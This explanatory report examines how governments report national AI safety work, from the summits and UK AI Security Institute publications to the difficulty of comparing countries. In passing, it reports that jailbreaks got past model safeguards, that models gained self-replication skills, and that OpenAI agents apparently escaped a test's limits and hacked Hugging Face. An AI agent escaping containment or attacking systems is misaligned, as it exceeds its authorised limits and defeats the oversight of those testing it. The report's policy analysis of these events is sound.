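# Government progress reports on national AI safety work: how they are produced and whether countries can be compared

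## What these reports are and what comparing them requires

A government progress report on AI safety is a document or formal statement in which a government describes what it has done, over some period, about the risks of artificial intelligence. In Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), for example, the British minister for AI told the House of Commons about incidents over the summer with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement), tests by the country's AI Security Institute, and the government's response. Other governments include similar information in summit announcements or in replies to questionnaires from international organisations. Because there is no common format, a reader who wants to know which of two countries is doing more first has to check whether their reports describe the same kind of thing, and often they do not.

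### The summits and the first institutes

The practice took shape in Britain, where the government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the taskforce was renamed and issued a "first progress report" in September, then became the AI Safety Institute in November. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests or studies advanced AI. The United States also announced one in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. All three could test models and write guidance but had no regulatory powers.

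Britain also hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government (2023). They acted because nobody fully understood what the most capable models could do, and the harm might be catastrophic. They agreed to develop testing tools and expertise inside government, and to meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but did not commit to reporting on their own work. However, governments used the first two summits to announce news about their institutes, according to Araujo and colleagues.

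At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity related goals and supported creating more institutes, according to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). That November, ten members, including Kenya and the United States, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British AI Security Institute has outlined the network's history.

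France called its summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Dozens of countries signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined (DW, 2025). Three days after the summit closed, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

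New Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). This time the United States and Britain did endorse the declaration, along with 85 other countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. A Swiss minister gave the date in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, which drew people from more than 170 countries (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

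### Who writes the reports

The documents that describe a country's work on AI safety fall into five kinds, depending on who holds the pen.

| Kind | Who writes it | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| A programme's account of itself | The ministry or institute that did the work | Its own records |
| A reply to a questionnaire | The national contact point, the official who answers an international body for a country | The government, in answer to questions that the international body chose |
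| A joint study | National experts together with an international body, as in UNESCO's readiness assessments | Documents and consultations inside the country |
| An audit | The supreme audit institution, a country's independent public auditor | Government files and interviews with officials |
| An outside score | A university, company or research group | Mostly public data, which the authors often combine into one number |

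The people closest to the work know the most about it and have the most reason to present it well. Their accounts still have value. For example, the government's own institute had reported some of the incidents that Narayan listed for Parliament. Outsiders have less reason to flatter, but they depend heavily on what governments choose to publish.

Two well-known publications can be mistaken for government progress reports. One comes from the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Since February 2025, organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI, most of them companies, have been able to answer 39 questions about how they manage risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects policy data, publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 24 submissions by late November 2025, nine of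 them from Japan and seven from the United States. Because the submissions describe how organisations manage risk, the nine from Japan reveal very little about the Japanese government's own work.

They also show that giving every organisation the same questions does not guarantee comparable answers, even when the designers want them. The replies ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practice across the whole company, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Bogen and colleagues concluded that the freedom that brought in such varied participants also made their answers hard to compare.

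The other publication is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people might manage them. It does not track what each government has done. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and staff of the British institute serve in the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

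### What "AI safety" covers

The signatories at Bletchley worried mainly about the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology or a loss of human control. In the same declaration, they said that fairness, privacy, human rights and bias also needed attention. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the first AI safety institute a similarly wide initial remit, covering everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

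Fifteen months later, the UK government narrowed the institute's remit. Its press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, added that the institute's work would not change, so the new name may overstate the shift. The American centre received a similar brief. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation abroad. The *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental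 effects, which the 2026 edition leaves to others.

The New Delhi summit covered a wider range of subjects again, and safety became a smaller part of the agenda. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. Another theme is "Secure and Trusted AI", under which the endorsers recognised voluntary measures led by industry. The word "safety" does not appear in the text, but India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used it in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, where he linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness.

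AI safety can also cover the ethics of AI, the subject of a UNESCO recommendation, and the state's own use of AI in schools, hospitals or welfare offices. A government that spends a year checking its welfare algorithms for discrimination has done a good deal of AI safety work by one of these meanings, but none that would belong in a report on dangerous capabilities in advanced models.

### Input, output and outcome

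Even when two governments mean the same thing by safety, they may count different stages of the work. Imagine a country, Norvia, whose AI safety institute has a budget of 20 million euros a year. The budget and the staff are inputs. In one year the institute runs 30 tests on AI models and publishes two guides for companies. The tests and guides are outputs. In one test, researchers find a trick that gets a chatbot to give usable help with a chemical weapon in one attempt out of five. They tell the developer, who fixes the fault, and the trick then works once in 500 attempts. If this makes an attack less likely, the lower risk is an outcome.

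The last step is by far the hardest to establish. The drop from one in five to one in 500 applies to only one trick on one model, and an attacker may simply use another. The developer might also have found the fault anyway, and attacks that never happen can't be counted. Budgets and tests are far easier to report, but neither shows by itself that anyone is safer. For example, Norvia could double its number of tests by making each one half as thorough.

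Some figures in progress reports fit none of these categories. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Legislators need to know this, and it took an institute's work to measure it. But the figure shows how fast the technology is advancing, not how well the government is keeping up.

### Five conditions for comparing two countries

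Norvia has five million people, and its neighbour Estmark, also imaginary, has fifty million. A fair comparison between them needs shared definitions, the same period, the same coverage of government, a suitable denominator and a check by someone other than the government concerned.

Take definitions first. Norvia reports 30 tests and Estmark 12, so Norvia seems more active. But Norvia's officials count every run of a set of questions as a test, and their 30 runs covered three models. Estmark's count a full examination of one model, lasting several weeks, and they examined twelve. Real spending figures contain the same trap. In Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, public AI spending from 2013 to 2024 comes to about $20.4 billion for the United States and $3.7 billion for Europe. The American figure includes contracts and grants, while the European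 one covers contracts. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of more than five to one, and nobody can tell from the totals how much of that is due to the grants. (Both figures cover AI of every sort, so they are no measure of safety work anyway.)

Differences in the period that funding covers cause trouble because governments like to announce large totals. Estmark promises its institute 60 million euros, three times Norvia's 20 million, but Estmark's money has to last five years. That makes 12 million a year, well below what Norvia spends. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed funding for the real institutes: £100 million until 2030 for Britain, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the United States, C$50 million with no stated period for Canada, and "unclear" for Japan and France. The British total is more than twelve times the American one, but spread evenly over seven years it is about £14 million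 a year, or some $18 million at 2024 exchange rates. That is less than twice the American amount if the American money was for a single year.

Coverage means which parts of government a report includes. Suppose Norvia reports 150 people working on AI safety because it adds the staff of a regulator and a defence laboratory to the 40 in its institute, while Estmark counts only the 60 in its institute. The European Union's AI Office raises this problem in practice because it regulates AI across the EU market and also does the kind of evaluation that the British and American institutes do. Comparing its budget with theirs would mean comparing spending on both regulation and testing with spending on testing alone.

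Unpublished government work distorts coverage in the other direction. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the American centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A count of American publications would show a fall in output whether or not testing had declined.

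A denominator is the quantity by which a total is divided to allow for size. Suppose Estmark records 400 serious AI incidents in a year among 40 million AI users, and Norvia records 50 among four million. Estmark has eight times as many incidents but a lower rate, with 10 per million users against Norvia's 12.5. For tests of advanced models, the number of such models on the market is a better denominator than population, since a small country faces much the same models as a large one. Dividing can also widen a gap. Stanford HAI puts British public spending on AI contracts at $1.6 billion and German spending at $505 million, and the difference is larger still per head because Germany has more people.

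Finally, someone other than the government that wrote a report has to check it. Suppose Norvia and Estmark both report that they have carried out 90 per cent of their AI safety plans. Estmark's auditor finds that the true figure is 60 per cent and publishes it, while nobody examines Norvia's. Estmark now looks far worse than Norvia because it was audited. In Britain, members of parliament have carried out such a check. Ten weeks after Narayan's statement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), set out ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to AI models. In a country with no such committee, a foreign reader might have only the minister's statement to rely on.

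## What governments report at the AI summits

At AI summits, governments describe their national work in ministers' speeches and press announcements. They also endorse a joint declaration, which does not cover any individual country's record. The Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations contain no template or deadline for national reports and do not make anyone responsible for following them up. Each country decides what to report, and the host, by setting the agenda, determines which topics countries have occasion to report on.

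### Bletchley and Seoul

On 4 September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, Britain published five objectives for it. They covered the risks of frontier AI, international collaboration, safety measures for organisations, research, and the good that AI could do. None included a request for governments to report on their own work. Seven AI companies, by contrast, published their safety policies a few days before the summit, where participants discussed them.

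According to the chair's summary by the UK government, many participants presented their domestic frameworks. Its examples are Britain's planned response to a consultation on AI regulation, the EU's AI Act, an American executive order together with voluntary measures, and China's governance framework. At the time, the British response did not exist, the EU was still negotiating its law, and the American president had only just signed the order. Listeners could learn what each government intended, but not which had made more progress. The UK, as host, also wrote the only joint account of these discussions and used it partly to set out its own priorities.

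In the Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, the signatories resolved to build risk-based policies "across our countries", while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. The clause allowing different approaches made it easier for China, the United States and the EU all to sign. It also means that nobody can call a signatory late, because each one chooses its own policy.

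Six months later in Seoul, some governments did have to report on their progress. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a leaders' session at which "a limited number of participants" would give an update on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. This is the nearest the summits have come to an official review of earlier promises. But the hosts did not name the participants in the programme or set common questions, and the governments were to assess themselves. On the second day, ministers were to present the work of their national AI safety institutes. Britain's institute had published a report on its tests just before the summit. A country with no institute would have had little to present there, however much it had done through its regulators.

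Two passages in the Seoul texts resemble a duty to report but do not create one. Both are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all three documents from the meeting. In a statement of intent on safety science, the leaders of ten countries and the EU wrote that they intended to coordinate their efforts to "report progress", among other aims, but did not specify to whom, how often or about what. In the other passage, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without countermeasures. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. That date applies to joint proposals, not national reports, and the ministers did not promise to meet it.

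The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, says that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" over the coming months. Readers who rely on it will think the 27 governments made a firmer commitment than they did.

Companies accepted stricter terms at the same summit, promising to present frameworks for managing risk by the time of the Paris meeting. After the deadline of 10 February 2025, a civil society group found that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The group could sort the firms this way because all sixteen had made the same promise with the same deadline, and no outsider could have done the same for governments, which had made no such shared promise.

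### Paris and New Delhi

The French hosts widened the programme. They invited about 90 countries, added science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events, and placed the safety work of the first two summits in one track, called "Trust", according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

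In the summit's joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the participants wrote that they had identified priorities and "launched concrete actions" in the public interest. The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, so no arrangement in it could have served as a rule for the whole summit series.

France did report on its own work at the Paris summit, in a government press release, *France 2030* (2025). In it, the official in charge of the national investment plan of the same name presented the results of 35 AI projects called "Convergence IA" challenges. Governments rarely bring results to a summit. However, the government had launched the projects only in November 2024, the people who ran the programme wrote the account of it, and the projects were about applying AI to social problems, not making AI safe.

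The larger French announcement in Paris was €109 billion for AI. In a later question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament contrasted this figure with the state auditor's finding that the government had barely acted on several priorities of its AI strategy, including training. The auditor also found that nobody led the strategy for eight months after the national coordinator left in July 2025. So French institutions did review France's promises, but it took a member of parliament to connect that review with the summit.

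The New Delhi declaration gave governments even less to report on. In the final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives: a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions, and a playbook on training workers. On security, they recognize a Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform for tools, benchmarks and good practice. Nearly every item is described as "voluntary", and the text does not mention the earlier summits or what became of their promises.

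Still, the list of endorsing countries has grown to 90, more than three times the number at Bletchley. Governments could endorse the text without changing anything at home, which probably helped. The most detailed account of a single country at New Delhi came from a side event and was a readiness report on India prepared with UNESCO.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations opened its own forum in July 2026. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, as a yearly meeting open to all member states. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. About 3,000 people took part, including more than 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE.

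Before the meeting, the United Nations invited governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to send written contributions on its themes and structure. It proposed four clusters: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries with and without access to it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The invitation asked for views, so a government could answer it fully without mentioning anything it had done. The United Nations received about 1,600 contributions, according to an automatic transcript of the opening, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Governments that had signed up in advance spoke during the thematic sessions, and the two co-chairs could draw on their remarks for a summary.

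In January, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The centre wanted governments to use the Dialogue's first two sessions to produce six things, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and guidelines for AI in the public sector. An agreed evaluation framework would at least have given governments the same list of tests to report against.

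The outcome was more general. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging. These were that AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; that gaps in infrastructure and skills decide which countries benefit; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These shared points don't cover any individual country's record.

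The first session had no earlier promises to review, and it had other purposes. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the session as a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation are closing fast. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be the first at which governments could report what they have done since the previous one. So far, the UN has announced the dates, two new co-chairs and a report from its scientific panel, which assesses AI and its effects.

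### From the host's agenda to the published text

The host's choice of themes influences what other governments announce at a summit. Switzerland began gathering ideas for its June 2027 summit at a roundtable in Zurich on 1 April 2026, for invited people from government, universities, companies and civil society. Two of the three moderators were senior Swiss officials, and the third had founded ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the event. The findings and other comments from the community went to a meeting in Bern twelve days later as ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). Once a host has settled its themes, ministries elsewhere can look for programmes of their own that fit, so an agenda that includes energy or skills will bring out announcements on those topics.

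The host then circulates a draft declaration. For the New Delhi summit, a working party of EU member states received a revised draft on 10 February 2026, nine days before governments adopted the text. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". Apart from a few corrections to the English, the rest is almost identical to the final version.

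Governments do most of the bargaining over such texts in private, but some of it became public in Paris because somebody leaked the draft. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. A subject may therefore be missing from a declaration because one government vetoed it, so its absence is little evidence of what the other governments are doing at home.

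Every endorser also needs clearance from its own authorities, and the EU's process is unusually well documented. On 5 February 2025, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, asked them in its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether they authorised the European Commission to endorse the Paris statement for the Union. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that voting ended at 19:09 the next day, after two extensions, with every delegation in favour. On 7 February, delegations received the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with a small change to the title, for adoption at the summit. The summit opened on 10 February, so the EU had approved the outcome before any minister in Paris had reported anything.

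A government can make a national announcement without any other government's consent. The ministries concerned agree on a press release and time it for the summit. France's release at New Delhi, for example, went out on the day of the declaration in the names of three ministers and the head of the investment plan. The national release and the joint text appear at about the same time, often on the same government website, although only the joint text was negotiated by dozens of governments.

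### Comparing the announcements from New Delhi

The French government's release *France 2030* (2026) announced a second season of the Convergence IA challenges, this time international and with a stronger social and geopolitical side. India, as host, presented two voluntary "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) described alongside the declaration. Nolan's headline gave an investment figure of $200 billion from the summit.

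Very little in these announcements can be compared. France launched a programme, and India gathered pledges for the future. The $200 billion is an input to the AI economy as a whole. Comparing it with the French challenges, or with the €109 billion from Paris, would not show which country takes more care over dangerous models. None of the announcements gives a figure for safety work over a stated period.

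Readers can compare a few plainer facts, such as which countries endorsed a declaration. The published list shows that India, France and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Britain had refused to sign in Paris but accepted the Indian wording. This does not show that Britain had moved closer to France on safety, because the two texts ask for different things.

Comparing one country's reports from two summits works better than comparing two countries' reports from the same summit. France announced results from 35 challenges in February 2025 and a second season of the same programme a year later, still run by Bruno Bonnell. A reader could check whether the first season had worked by following the 35 projects by name. This would compare France only with itself, on a subject not closely related to safety, but the definitions would stay the same.

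### Whether to give the summits more structure

The best-known proposal for change comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. In a January 2025 memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) advised governments to make the improvised series of meetings more formal. Organisers of earlier summits had taken part in a workshop for the memo. Eighteen months later, in a paper with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, the office that does a summit's administrative work. They think this limits the series' long-term effect on policy.

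Their remedy has four parts, which the first memo describes in more detail. First, the summits would have two tracks. In one, a core group would deal with the most advanced AI. The memo suggests sixteen possible members, including China, India, the EU and the United States, and leading companies would also take part. In the other, a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public, on an agenda chosen by the host. Second, a small permanent team would stay on from one summit to the next. Third, the previous, current and next hosts would work together on a multi-year plan. Fourth, ministers and technical officials would hold smaller meetings between the yearly summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.

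The small team and the interim meetings matter most for progress reports. At present, a new host receives no records of who promised what, and has no particular reason to ask about promises made at another country's summit. A permanent team could keep a list of promises and ask the same governments the same question in consecutive years. It would still need agreed definitions, because the companies' answers to the G7 were not comparable even though the questions were the same.

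There is a good case for leaving the summits as they are, and Velasco and colleagues make much of that case themselves. Governments joined because joining required little of them. A host that can shape the meeting around its own interests will put its head of government behind it, and the attention helps negotiators get promises from the others. Fixed rules might drive countries away, and a secretariat costs money. The summits had also been held regularly and produced the company commitments without any formal structure. In their memo, though, Velasco and colleagues concede that determined leaders in Britain and France may have contributed as much to the early successes as the loose format did.

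Later events give some support to both sides. The Paris text imposed no reporting duty, but the United States and Britain still refused to sign it, so informality does not guarantee agreement. Both endorsed the New Delhi text, which was full of voluntary initiatives. A stricter text that required a national report every year would probably have had fewer than 90 endorsers. But a few countries answering the same questions would be more useful for comparison than many answering none. The two-track plan is an attempt to get both wide endorsement and comparable answers from a smaller group.

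Meanwhile, outsiders have begun to do some of the record-keeping. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies and civil society groups, promised to track past and future summit commitments. The companies' promises from Seoul will be easier to check than most of what governments have signed.

Political support for common reporting may be weakening. On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers of the G20, a group of the largest economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while allowing for international discussion. The same sentence appears in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the ministers adopted alongside their statement. The endorsers in New Delhi had already agreed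 to respect national sovereignty, but only in a passing phrase in the preamble to the text they endorsed.

The ministers encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", and they want governments to assess trials of AI in public services with metrics made for each use. Such metrics can help a health ministry decide whether to keep a system for booking appointments, but they will not help anyone compare that ministry with one abroad that has written its own metrics.

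The UK government, which holds the G20 presidency for 2027, published the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) two days after the meeting. The agreed wording leaves the UK free to invite other members to exchange information about AI safety, but gives it no mandate to ask them for a common report.

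## What national AI safety institutes publish about their own work

The summits give AI safety institutes an audience about once a year, but the institutes can report on their own work at any time. Britain's institute wrote a series of short progress reports in its first year, a long study of AI models in December 2025 and a letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026. Its parent department also covers it in an annual report to Parliament. Few figures appear in more than one of these documents, so readers have to piece together whether the institute is doing more than it did two years ago.

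### The fourth progress report

The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) came out just before the Seoul summit. The institute's chair wrote it in the first person for the general public, and partly for potential recruits. It ends with a link to its job vacancies.

Most of the institute's progress report is about building an organisation. When the chair arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), and plans for an office in San Francisco. It had also arranged to work with its American and Canadian counterparts. The chair then lists three "products": the first published results of the institute's model tests, a free software library called Inspect for running them, and the interim version of the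 international scientific report on AI safety.

The researchers are an input and the products are outputs, but the other obvious input, the institute's budget, is missing. The findings, all about publicly available AI models, take up only two sentences. The models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses in some fields but struggled in others, and even basic "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) worked on them. The chair did not name the models. Companies had agreed at Bletchley to let the institute test models before release. The chair mentioned one such test and "real engagement" from the leading firms, and said more news would follow. The chair left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy" inside government.

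Counting staff made sense at that stage. An institute with one researcher can't test much, so growing to 30 in a year was real progress that anyone could understand. But headcount becomes less informative as an institute grows. Going from 100 researchers to 130 may or may not lead to better tests, and a reader would have to look at the work itself to find out.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It made much more public in December 2025 with its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together its tests of more than 30 models. The report was written for governments, industry and the public, to cut through hype and misinformation, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*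 (2025).

The main figures are about what models can do. To measure hacking skill, for example, the testers give a model cyber tasks, such as finding a weakness in code. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person. The model normally tries each task ten times, and the testers work out the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

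The testers also measured skills that a model would need to copy itself without human help, and success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In a biology study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet.

Some safeguards had improved. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did to jailbreak another released six months earlier. Still, the testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

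The institute discloses much of what it left out. It withheld details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and it did not aim to compare particular models or developers. Many results are aggregates, and some charts plot the best score any model has reached so far, so their lines can never fall. These charts show what the most capable AI can do, which officials worried about misuse need to know, but they would not show a company's newest model doing worse than its previous one.

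The summary gives no figures for the institute's own staff or finances, so someone who had read only this and the May 2024 progress report could not tell how the organisation had grown in between. The older kind of reporting continued elsewhere. Four days after the factsheet appeared, the institute's director looked back on the year's "biggest achievements" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) and praised the team for answering "the call" to help steer AI safely.

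### The department's annual report

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which must present its accounts to the House of Commons. The department's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) covers all its work in the year to 31 March 2026, from broadband to quantum computers, and the institute is a small part of it. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, did not mention the institute in her opening statement, but the department's top official, Emran Mian, wrote that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. He also called it the leading government capability of its kind in the world, without naming any other country's institute.

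Mian's figure of 30 models is almost certainly a running total, because the Trends Report had given the same figure for two years of testing, and it came out more than three months before the department's year ended. The number of models tested during 2025–26 remains unknown. The staff figures are also hard to compare, because the institute counted "technical researchers" in 2024, while Mian counted "technical staff", a term that could also cover engineers who run the computers. The organisation has clearly grown a great deal, but dividing 100 by 30 would not give a reliable growth rate.

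*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), a generally positive opinion piece, cites the annual report for its statement that the institute has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" in models before release. "Dozens" could mean 24 or 90, and the figure doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many of them the companies fixed. Without that information, a larger number might mean better testing or worse models.

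The department has twelve key indicators, including 4G coverage, new companies worth more than a billion dollars and the share of businesses that use AI. None measures the safety of advanced AI. The institute comes under an aim called "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the percentage of adults who report having met potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period. That figure could improve even if AI models became much more dangerous, or worsen as they became safer. The department's year-end list of its ten main risks also omits the misuse of advanced models and loss of control over them.

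The department also changed its aims during the year. It began with three and replaced them with four in December 2025, after a new secretary of state arrived. It then reported its performance for the year against the new aims. It never published the plan containing the original three, so readers can't check the results against what officials had been working to for the first eight months.

Next year's figures may be even harder to compare with these. By September 2026 the minister for AI belonged to both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the institute's money and staff move to a different department's accounts, anyone comparing the totals will have to check that they still cover the same things.

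### Why a model's test result does not measure a country

In 2026, the AI Security Institute published a comparison of the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. It reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

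This is useful to a government. Developers of a closed model can block a dangerous user or add a safeguard after release, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. If a closed model learns to break into a certain kind of network in January, officials used to have until July at the earliest before an open model could do the same. Now they may have only until May. (The gap is an average over many tasks, so no single skill need follow this timetable.)

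But the result does not show whether Britain is doing well. The gap would be just as wide if the institute had half its staff or did not exist, though without the institute British ministers would know less about it. People in Japan and Australia can download the same two models, so their governments face the same gap of four to seven months. An institute in either country that ran the same tests properly would publish nearly the same numbers, however much its government had done about the danger.

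The figures for the doubling time of cyber tasks also differ. The Trends Report put it at about eight months, while Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that it was five. The length of task that a model can manage grows a little less than threefold in a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second. The two figures may not measure the same thing, though, because the Trends Report used tasks that models complete half the time, while Narayan spoke of tasks that they complete "reliably".

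The results on safeguards come closer to measuring the effect of government work, because the institute tells companies about weaknesses they can then fix. But as with Norvia's chatbot, the developer might have found the fault anyway, and because the results are aggregated, outsiders can't tell which faults the testers reported or what the developer changed.

The British government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of parliament (Rough, 2026). By that definition, progress would mean fewer or smaller harms. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined. This is roughly a measure of harm, but it is hard to judge government policy by it. Attackers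 may have become more active, or victims may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks and more willing to report them.

One could still judge the institute's testing fairly by how soon after a model's release its testers finish, whether other laboratories get the same results when they repeat the tests, and what officials or companies did with the findings. Publishing those facts every year would give a government a real record of its institute's work.

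### Testing without a right of access

All of this testing depends on companies agreeing to it. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee raised concerns in 2024 about press reports that the institute could not access some models before release. The companies had voluntarily promised this access at Bletchley. By July 2026, Mian described agreements with all the major developers, which suggests that the arrangement had become firmer.

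The British institute's access to new models was less firm than it looked. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access resumed after 17 days. A reader of the annual report two months earlier would have had no reason to expect the interruption. It also shows a weakness in using "models tested" to measure an institute's work, because the number can fall either when testers slow down or when companies stop sending them models.

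By then, members of parliament were pressing the government on voluntary arrangements. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules there were for reporting such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). If ministers depend on companies to disclose their accidents, they can tell Parliament only what the companies choose to reveal or what comes out some other way.

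A second committee opened an inquiry in October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence first, then representatives of four large AI companies, and then the institute alongside senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Hearings like this differ from the institute's own publications because committee members choose the questions.

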